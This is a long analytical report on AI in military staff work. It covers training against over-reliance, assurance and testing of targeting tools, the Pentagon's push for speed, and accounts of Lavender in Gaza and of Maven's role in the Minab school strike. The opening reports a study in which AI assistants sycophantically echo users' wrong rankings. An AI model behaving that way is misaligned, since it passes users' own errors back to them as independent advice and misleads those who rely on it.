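Language models tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, so staff officers who consult a chatbot risk mistaking their own opinion for independent advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a short training in prompting. After the training, the assistant repeated fewer of the users' wrong rankings, but errors still spread from the conversation into its advice. In a staff exercise, half of the teams could tell the chatbot which plan they prefer, while the other half ask for the main objections to each plan without revealing a preference. Comparing the answers would show how much the chatbot had repeated the first group's views. Instructors could test whether the lesson lasted by setting a new problem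 with a known flaw in the obvious plan and counting how many officers find the flaw and report it in their briefing.

The main danger for commanders is approving a list because it is marked "confirmed". Instructors could give each commander the two kinds of list from the vehicle example, one careful and one deferential, and ten minutes to question the staff. The commander should approve the careful list and send the other back. Someone who sends both back has learned only to be suspicious, so some trials should contain two good lists. This exercise would fit into the Army's two-hour overview. Commanders also decide how much other people rely on a system, and Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures can require more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies. Commanders should therefore practise writing the order that limits or suspends a system's use.

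Legal advisers should practise tracing evidence to its source, because they may otherwise count the same evidence twice. In one exercise, a target folder cites an image label, a map symbol and an intelligence summary, but the symbol and the summary both come from the label. The adviser traces each item to its origin and writes advice on whether the identification is sufficient. Another folder, equally neat, should contain independent confirmation from a second sensor. Experienced lawyers who don't know which folder is which can then mark the advice. The training has worked if advisers ask for more evidence on the weak folder but not on the sound one.

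A supplier's impressive test score can mislead buyers and testers. In the earlier vehicle example, a detector that never flagged anything would be right 95 per cent of the time. Trainees could receive a supplier's report with a similar figure and write an acceptance test. Instructors would then run it on several versions of the product with hidden faults, including one that lost an old ability in an update, and count how many faults the test exposes. JSP 936 requires buyers to make suppliers demonstrate competence. Buyers who cannot judge the demonstration need outside experts, whose job under the policy includes supervising the ministry's staff and developing their competence.

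A pass in any of these exercises should also expire. CSET recommends formal examinations for people whose work with the software contributes to lethal operations, and regular certification for their units. A major software update should trigger a new test as well.

### When juniors stop doing the work

All these exercises require trainees to know the job well enough to recognise a wrong answer. Much of that knowledge comes from routine work that software is taking over. Stenson (2026), in *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills*, describes a retired logistics officer, Jeffrey Chamberlain, who leads a team that writes operations orders. He wants to build an "OPORD in a Box" to automate the documents, so that leaders can leave what he calls the "nugwork" and concentrate on planning, training and execution. He may be right about today's leaders, who learned to plan before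 such tools existed. But a lieutenant who only ever edits drafts might reach colonel without learning to notice when a plan omits something as basic as fuel.

This lieutenant never acquires the skill, which is a different problem from an experienced officer getting rusty. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) discusses both possibilities and whether people would notice them. Its main comparison is with the aircraft autopilot, which reduced fatigue and made flying safer, although automation can also make people cross-check information less often. Refresher exercises may be enough for the experienced officer, but not for the lieutenant, who never learned the skill.

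The evidence that giving juniors less practice will weaken military judgement is indirect. Some of it comes from the radiologists, among whom the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best. If their experience was the reason, juniors who get less practice will be more likely to follow the system when it is wrong. One remedy is to have junior analysts label every twentieth image before they see the detector's answer. They would keep practising, supervisors would have a record of how their skill changes, and commanders would get an independent check on the detector. Junior staff officers could likewise write one order in ten themselves, then compare it with the software's draft.

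Armed forces also need these skills when the software is unavailable. *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the US Army is putting renewed emphasis on maps and compasses because soldiers may lose access to GPS and radio. Headquarters have a harder problem because they may lose staff as well as skills. If twenty people with Maven do the work of 2,000, then without it they can produce about 1 per cent of the usual output, assuming each can do no more by hand than their predecessors could. Terrill notes that the Marine Corps has already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Exercises in returning to manual methods should therefore make commanders choose which few tasks the headquarters will continue, and measure how long the staff take to do them correctly.

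## What evidence is needed before a system is used, and who must accept it?

Before the armed forces use a system, someone has to decide that it is good enough. That decision should rest on assurance, meaning evidence arranged as an argument that people can rely on the system for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence wants confidence in a system to match how heavily people rely on it, so a tool that ranks targets needs far stronger evidence than one that sorts leave requests. A high test score is not enough for either tool, because the test may not have resembled the real work.

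### A short argument for a target-ranking tool

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains how such an argument works in a framework for the Pentagon. A claim is a statement in which the people concerned need sufficient confidence, and an assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the claim is true. The main claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve what its owners intend without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Developers divide this into subclaims and collect evidence for each. They also need to explain why the evidence supports the subclaim, a step that is easy to leave out. For example, a score of 95 per cent on pictures of desert is good evidence of how a system will perform in deserts, but it supports a claim about European farmland only if there is reason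 to think the landscape makes no difference.

Suppose a corps headquarters wants a tool that ranks vehicles detected in drone images by the threat they pose. Only trained targeting analysts would use it, and only with daylight images of farmland from two models of drone. The table sets out a short assurance argument for this tool, using invented figures that match those for the careful analyst in the earlier vehicle example.

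| Part | Subclaim | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The training and test images resemble those the tool will receive | Records of each image's place, time and drone; a second check of some labels | Test results carry over only to similar images |
| Model | It flags 90% of military vehicles and only 5% of civilian ones, and ranks launchers above lorries | Results on images the developers never had | Developers could not have tuned the model to these images |
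| Interface | Analysts can see how old an entry is and open the image behind it | A trial in which analysts look for out-of-date entries that testers have planted | Finding them shows that analysts notice the date as well as having it on the screen |
| Users | Analysts keep 90% of correct entries and reject 80% of wrong ones | A trial with known errors and a normal workload | The people in the trial have the same job and training as the users |
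| Updates | Each new version is at least as good as the last | The same tests before every release, and a log of versions | A fault from an update should show up as a fall in the results |

As in the vehicle example, the analysts' final list would contain 95 wrong entries out of 500. Someone has to judge whether this is safe enough, given the later checks by targeting staff and lawyers. More testing would make the numbers more certain but could not settle how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Kapusta and colleagues set no limit on that risk and prescribe no roles, so an armed force that adopts their framework has to set the limit and assign the roles itself.

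Suppose the headquarters now gives accounts to battalion staff officers who have no training in imagery. The data, the model and the update procedure are unchanged, so the evidence for them is still valid. The subclaim about users is no longer supported, because the trial involved only analysts. If the new officers defer to the tool as the less careful analyst did, their list will contain 380 civilian vehicles instead of 95. The interface trial must also be repeated, because it showed only that analysts could find old entries. The analysts can continue to use the tool, because the evidence about them is unchanged. For the same reason, test results from Maven's early users would be weak evidence about the roughly 50,000 people who joined between January and September 2026.

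JSP 936 requires teams to re-examine human control and accountability when the context of use changes, and to repeat the ethical risk assessment when material changes to a project's scope alter its risks. It doesn't specifically mention new groups of users, but the ranking tool shows why a force should treat adding one as a material change.

Putting all the evidence into one argument can also expose faults that specialists miss when each checks only their own area. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, cyber testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both approve the robot, but neither has considered whether an enemy could make it move dangerously by showing its camera a doctored image. However, the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved and may collect mostly favourable evidence,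 so a reviewer with no stake in the project should try to refute each subclaim. For large projects and those with significant ethical risk, JSP 936 recommends an independent assurance mechanism.

### Why a requirement disappears inside a learned model

Suppose a tool must drop any entry more than six hours old. An engineer can turn this requirement into a detailed instruction to compare the image's timestamp with the current time, then point to the line of code that does so and the test that checks it.

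Nobody can trace the requirement to rank launchers above timber lorries in this way, because training spreads what the model learns across its internal values. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that an image model may have hundreds of millions of these values and that they generally have no straightforward interpretation. No single value stands for "launcher", and changing one may affect several labels. An engineer can therefore inspect the whole model without finding where, or whether, it meets the requirement.

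JSP 936 requires teams to make up for the missing trace by showing that the training method and data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. Where a requirement can be broken down in the ordinary way, teams should still document and trace it as they would for other software. This is a good reason to keep the six-hour rule in ordinary code rather than rely on the model to learn it. For AI with major or higher risk, teams should also record why they chose AI over an existing technology, and get agreement at the appropriate level.

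Testing has to make up for what inspection cannot show, but the guidebook warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. If a system made a serious error, such as ranking a field hospital as a command post, in 1 per cent of cases, the probability of seeing no such errors in 299 independent tests would be just under 5 per cent. Testers would therefore need 299 tests without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent. To meet even the 1 per cent standard separately for every combination of three light levels, four kinds of weather and four landscapes, they would need more than 14,000.

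Testers must therefore choose which conditions matter most, and the assurance argument has to justify leaving out the rest. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, when their findings can still change the design. It also suggests formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that part of a system has a certain property. For example, a proof might establish that no entry on the no-strike list can reach the ranked list, but not that the no-strike list is complete.

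### From conditions of use to the next update

Assurance begins with defining the conditions in which the system will be used and how well it must perform in them. When AI replaces an existing process, JSP 936 allows a team to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This standard is sensible, but it requires figures for how often people made mistakes in the old process, which a force may never have collected.

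The team then analyses hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. For the ranking tool, these include an old image, a decoy, one vehicle counted twice, and a data feed that is lost while the list still looks complete. JSP 936 requires teams to report any new hazard to the people responsible for the safety of the wider system. Teams must also consider failures that spread between systems, for example when a detector's false label raises a vehicle's rank and then appears in an AI-written summary.

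Developers need three separate sets of data. They use training data to build the model and test data to decide when it has learned enough. A different team then uses verification data to check the finished model. The test data cannot be used for this check because the developers may have adjusted the model many times to improve its score on that set.

The sets are hard to keep separate. A drone that films at 25 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in a twenty-minute flight. If developers divide these at random, almost identical pictures of the same lorry will end up in all three sets, and the model can score well by memorising the lorry. It is better to keep all the frames from one flight in the same set, and JSP 936 recommends collecting verification data separately where possible.

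The mix of examples also matters. JSP 936 notes that training data may need extra examples of rare objects so that the model learns to recognise them, but that equal numbers of rare and common objects in a test can be very misleading. If the test contained equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, about 95 per cent of the ranking tool's flags would be right, compared with 49 per cent in the earlier example.

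JSP 936 requires the tool to be tested at and beyond the edge of its approved conditions, so testers would add dusk, fog, camouflage and images from an unfamiliar camera. In such conditions, the best result may be that the tool ranks nothing. The policy distinguishes between a system that fails safe and one that "fails operational", meaning that it keeps working in some form. The ranking tool could fail operational by showing the detections in no order, with a warning. Whether failing safe or failing operational is better depends on what the analysts would do without the tool, so the force should decide this before a crisis.

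A tool that meets its specification may still not be much use. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the user's need. For example, an artillery officer may find a perfect ranking of threats unhelpful if it ignores which of them the guns can reach. JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in developing and testing a system and its updates. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, argues that wider use of AI makes it more important to measure usability and operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and that surveys are often the only way to measure them. But surveys are a poor way to measure whether operators catch errors, so testers should also plant known errors in the same trials.

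Once the system is in service, the force must monitor its performance and the conditions in which it operates. Performance is difficult to monitor because nobody may ever learn whether a distant vehicle was a launcher. Teams can watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the mix of labels or in how often analysts reject an entry, and then independently check a random sample.

Monitoring also makes it possible to enforce JSP 936's rule that a force must withdraw a system, pending a review, if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. The rule covers ethical as well as technical faults, and teams must also halt development safely if a project presents unacceptable ethical risks. The withdrawal rule works only if someone has defined the bounds in advance. For the ranking tool, one bound might be 30 wrong entries in a random sample of 100. The careful analysts' list would almost never exceed that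 number, but the list from users who defer to the tool nearly always would.

Teams must repeat much of this work when they update a system. A model retrained to recognise a new vehicle can get worse at recognising an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to test both existing and new behaviour after every update to the AI. They must also show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the computer or operating system that runs it. Kapusta and colleagues add reassessment at regular intervals and whenever someone identifies a possible new risk.

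### Who accepts the risk

In Kapusta and colleagues' framework, a system counts as assured only when the relevant people have enough confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. British policy is more specific about who these people are. Each use of AI receives an ethical risk rating based on the likelihood and severity of harm, and this rating determines who must approve the project.

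| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval in JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, ministers |
| Major | Oversight across defence, for example by the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The main budget-holding organisation, which may delegate the decision |

Even a cheap project can reach a minister if its ethical risk is high enough. AI that contributes to physical attacks, or that is novel or contentious, also receives special attention. The ministry's AI policy unit must be told about such projects when their risk is high enough to be owned at the top of the department.

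The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the controls are in place and working as intended. This is a weakness because the main control on the ranking tool is the analyst's check, and the studies of reliance give good reason not to assume that people catch a machine's errors. A team that assumes the check works could rate the tool "moderate" and approve it without anyone outside the organisation seeing it. The team should instead rate the tool using the share of errors that analysts caught in the trial, and consider a higher rating if there was no trial.

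Approvers cannot read every test log, so projects summarise the evidence on cards. According to Whittaker, the Defence AI Centre's handbook provides templates for short model cards that cover a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. These help teams track their models and decide whether to reuse one elsewhere. A system card helps assess the whole system, including its deployed models, its surroundings and the risks of combining them. The detector's model card might give its error rate at dusk, while the tool's system card would record which drones supply it and who has an account. If the battalion officers were given accounts, the system card would need updating but the model card would not. Teams are supposed to keep model cards up to date. An old card could be worse than none if it reassures people by describing a version that is no longer running.

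Several other readers need the same evidence. Testers need access to the model, the original data and requirements they can measure. They cannot test a requirement such as "accurate enough for operations". A risk owner, the person who accepts responsibility for a risk, needs fewer numbers and a franker account of what nobody knows. JSP 936 requires teams to tell this person about any remaining security weaknesses and any failures they could not design out. It also makes risk owners responsible for judging, throughout the system's life, whether the evidence is adequate.

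A commander could manage with a single page that gives the approved conditions, the most common serious errors, the version and date of the last test, and what to do when conditions change. Most of this is of little use unless the commander can tell when conditions have changed. If the ranking tool is approved only for daylight, it should warn its users at dusk so that headquarters staff don't have to remember the restriction.

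Allies have to judge a system for themselves, often with less access. When British forces use foreign AI, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the evidence must include a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with that policy. In both cases, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, so an ally may see only a summary of the tests. The ally could get round this by running its own verification images through the system in a secure facility, so that neither side has to hand over its data. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard when the ministry published JSP 936.

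### Testing under pressure for speed

All these steps take time, and the Pentagon is now under strong instructions to move faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026 lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Officials must also arrange to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. In a speech that month, Hegseth said that barriers in areas including testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo also changed the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI.

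The case for moving quickly is that military AI is a race in which a late system may be worth little. The memo accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The memo proposes to learn from use by giving operators new software, gathering their feedback within days and updating the software faster than an enemy can adapt. One of its leading projects would develop AI agents for decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

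Much of this is reasonable, because keeping an old system also has risks. If approval takes a year, the supplier may have replaced the model by the time it is certified, and staff may have spent that year working from outdated spreadsheets. Field use can also reveal faults that no laboratory test would find. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, had already called for a strategic shift in testing that went beyond the existing procurement system. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that weapons programmes involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep consulting users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations.

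However, those reforms would spread testing across a system's life, whereas a waiver can remove a test altogether. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, an article on procurement law, argues that the January strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. It also warns that the Pentagon is losing the procurement staff who would need to exercise the extra discretion. Before the strategy appeared, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that testing and risk assessment typically take significantly longer than the Pentagon had allowed for its 2025 contracts with AI companies.

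Learning from use also works much better for some software than for others. A clerk who receives a badly drafted travel form will notice and complain, but an analyst may never find out that the tool ranked a lorry as a launcher. Feedback collected within days could therefore be mostly about things users can easily see, such as the screen layout. The memo calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and "mission impact" but doesn't mention error rates, and a tool that produces wrong targets quickly could do well on the first two measures.

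Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many barriers had to go, but they distinguish security accreditation from capability evaluation. Security accreditation establishes whether software would endanger the network that hosts it, and a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Capability evaluation establishes whether the software does what its supplier claims, and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up accreditation and keep evaluation as an independent requirement. In their view, the Pentagon lacks the staff, computing power and data for proper evaluation, and relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models.

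The ranking tool supports their view that capacity is the main problem. If testers already had 14,000 labelled images and the model took a second on each, they could retest a new version in about four hours. A trial with analysts might take another week. Thirty days would be enough for a narrow tool with a good test set and people ready to run it. A general-purpose language model is much harder to retest, because someone first has to decide which of its many uses to test and what a right answer looks like, and waiving a requirement makes neither decision easier. The Pentagon's guidebook left the problems of testing generative AI to a future edition.

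The public evidence since January concerns oversight capacity more than the quality of particular tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts had reduced DOT&E's ability to oversee 173 weapons programmes. Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more of them to cover, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of delivering weapons with undocumented faults. The cuts followed a May 2025 order, so the January strategy did not cause them, and GAO examined weapons in general, not AI systems in particular. Maven does not appear among the department-wide or Army programmes in DOT&E's latest annual report, although other bodies may have tested it. The office responsible for AI ethics had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio,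 2026).

The most recent public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when, Kane and Chaudhry report, it identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps. On accuracy alone, Maven would have failed the British test of being no riskier than the process it replaced. It could still have been useful to analysts who reviewed the objects it marked, and the models may have improved a great deal since. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its leading AI projects. By August it had set up none of the three bodies that Congress had authorised to improve testing and oversight, although the deadlines had passed.

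Deployment has also been slower than promised. Hegseth said in January that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the Pentagon's chatbot portal that month. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it arrived with ChatGPT on 31 August. Both had clearance to handle sensitive unclassified data, but this clearance concerns data security and does not show that their answers are accurate. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a project the Army has since started to accredit suppliers' software faster, and its plan to use advanced AI models in the security testing. The project may well shorten the slower of Kane and Chaudhry's two checks, but it does not provide the other.

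Official policy has moved back towards testing, at least on paper. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, calls for rapid adoption but requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, verification and validation. It gave officials 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard test methods and a joint assurance strategy for review. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum brings testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration used a civilian standards body. Military testers can work with secret data and realistic missions, but they belong to the organisation that has been ordered to adopt AI quickly.

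Two senators have proposed a bill that would require more information from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies would have to report important model weaknesses within seven days of finding that they are material, and certify at least every 90 days that their earlier information was still accurate and complete. The Pentagon could learn from this when a system needs retesting, but it would still need its own testers to do the work.

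## What happened when these systems were used in Gaza and Iran?

Tests can only estimate how people will behave when they use a system in wartime. Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran provide some evidence of how they behaved. The evidence is uneven because neither armed force has published the logs, target folders or error rates needed to settle the main disputes. Much of the detail comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously, and some of them may have had reasons to blame or defend the software.

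### Gaza: recommending buildings and rating people

Israel has acknowledged one of its two best-known systems. In November 2023 its military's website described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which quickly recommends targets for a human analyst to check. These targets are reportedly buildings and other structures. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that year that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. With AI, he said, its targeting directorate produced 100 a day during a short war in 2021, and the military attacked about half of them. These figures don't show how accurate the targeting was.

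The main account of the Lavender program is *Lavender* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that the program used surveillance data to score Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person entered the family home.

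According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. Commanders then approved general use of its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man, and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". That check could not catch a man listed by mistake. The officers said the people listed by mistake included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name with a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone.

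If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had only a loose connection to a militant group or none. But the officers also said the score needed to mark someone as a militant kept changing. Lowering it would lengthen the list and probably increase the share of errors, so the error rate from the original sample would no longer apply. One source said the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Any check that used the same loose definition would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

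The short reviews seem to result as much from a staffing choice as from the technology. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Thirty analysts could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same period.

These accounts also seem to conflict with *Black Box Warfare*, the experiment in which Israeli personnel were wary of AI advice. One explanation is that the analysts in Gaza were following orders. Abraham's sources said the military expected analysts to treat Lavender's output almost as an order and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. If so, the over-reliance began with the deployer, and training individual analysts to be sceptical would have done little to reduce it.

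Human officers approved the strikes. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and said commanders accepted more than 100 for some senior ones. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said its forces had followed the law.

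The Israeli military disputes most of the rest. In replies to +972 Magazine and the Guardian in 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The written rules could require this even if an analyst spent only 20 seconds on a name. Review logs would show how long analysts took, but Israel has not released any. It is also unknown how many of the marked people the military attacked, how many of those were wrongly marked, and what lawyers saw before each strike.

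An armed force without AI can still mistake a policeman for a fighter, and a looser limit on civilian deaths would be dangerous however the target list was made. But a human process that found 50 targets a year could not have produced 37,000 names, so without Lavender, many of the people it marked in error would probably never have come to an analyst's attention.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Maven helped produce the target lists. Anthropic's language model Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders could ask, for example, for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by strategic importance. After a strike,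 the system could review the damage reports.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data. In a video statement carried by Newswav, he added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not say which targets the tools had proposed.

Reports differ on how much the AI contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that fixed sites such as bases normally come from lists the US has compiled over decades, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or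 moving targets. The accounts are compatible if "suggesting" a target means choosing it from an existing list.

This also means that 86 seconds is the interval between strikes, not the time anyone had to review a target. Staff could have examined a naval base months earlier. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) is more relevant to review time. It summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review said that work on the target list that used to take hours now took minutes.

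### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 that first morning, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to collect their children. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars puts the toll at between 157 and 168.

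The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk missile hitting the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The number of missiles that hit the school is still uncertain.

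The building had once belonged to the base. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the two from 2013 to 2016. The school later had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed it as a military site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed that label to Centcom, whose officers used it to create the target coordinates.

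Estimates of the intelligence's age range from seven years to more than ten, partly because they measure different things. RUSI calls the targeting data roughly nine years out of date, which fits Torpey's report that the school's separate walls and entrances were complete by 2017. The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, the planners had pictures from about 2019, and an image from 2018 already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Their pictures would then have been recent enough to show the school, and the failure would have been that nobody corrected an old label to match them.

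One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complained in a letter that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Depending on what the database recorded, each revalidation may have given the old judgement a newer date.

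Other safeguards were weak too. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the centre's work updating lists of protected sites stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Centcom's own team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and no such team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Looking up 1,000 sites on public maps and websites, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or just over two working days for the original team of ten.

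### Did anyone see a warning?

The reporting gives two accounts of what happened next, and it is unclear how they fit together. In July, sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in important databases that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Centcom did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

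The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September blamed trust in Maven as well as bad intelligence and old imagery. They said the Minab site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag old records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. An operator who thinks the software checks dates will assume that an unflagged record is current.

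Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and the recommendation in another, so that commanders received the alerts but Maven's users did not. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the users saw no warning, the remedy is to connect the databases and teach people what Maven does not check. If senior commanders saw the warning and went ahead, neither step would have stopped them.

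There were other chances to catch the mistake. Human reviewers would normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. But they would request that comparison only if they already suspected a problem, and someone with an outdated file had little reason to suspect one. American procedures also include an optional vetting step to test the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether the vetting took place.

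From what officials have described, the error behind this strike was already in the data that people gave to Maven. The building was in the database before the war began, so Maven's record in recognising objects explains little about the strike. Pentagon data from 2024 put its accuracy below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, as Air Force Times notes in discussing Minab, but the sky over the city was clear.

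### What the companies and officials reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. No public evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned, but software can work as specified and still mislead people who expect more of it. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said that the features had already caught some anomalies. Palantir could therefore build the protection that some users thought they already had, though it is unknown whether anyone had asked for it earlier.

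Claude's part is even less certain. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic was by then in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. His answer suggests that a developer may be unable to find out how its model contributed to a particular attack. Someone with access to Maven's records would have to establish whether Claude summarised a document about the site, helped to rank the site or played no part in the strike.

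Officials have also argued that AI was not the cause. In March, people briefed on the Pentagon's early findings told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said much the same. These statements came six months before Bloomberg's report and before investigators had finished, so the later account deserves more weight on how people used Maven. The accounts are partly compatible, since over-relying on software is also a human error.

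### An inquiry without a published result

Cohen's sources said the Pentagon had enough information within a week to conclude that the United States was responsible. By then analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment. The third, in which the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. A US official said a separate investigation by an officer from outside Centcom was meant to replace this stage. But one of Cohen's sources said both could have been done at the same time.

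That officer submitted a report to Centcom in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures going back years at several levels of the organisation. Other sources said that Centcom had restricted access to the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain and accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

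President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that anyone would ever know. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter, reports that Admiral Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. If the report is accurate, this is the closest thing to an official admission.

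In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House and State Department rejected the report, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

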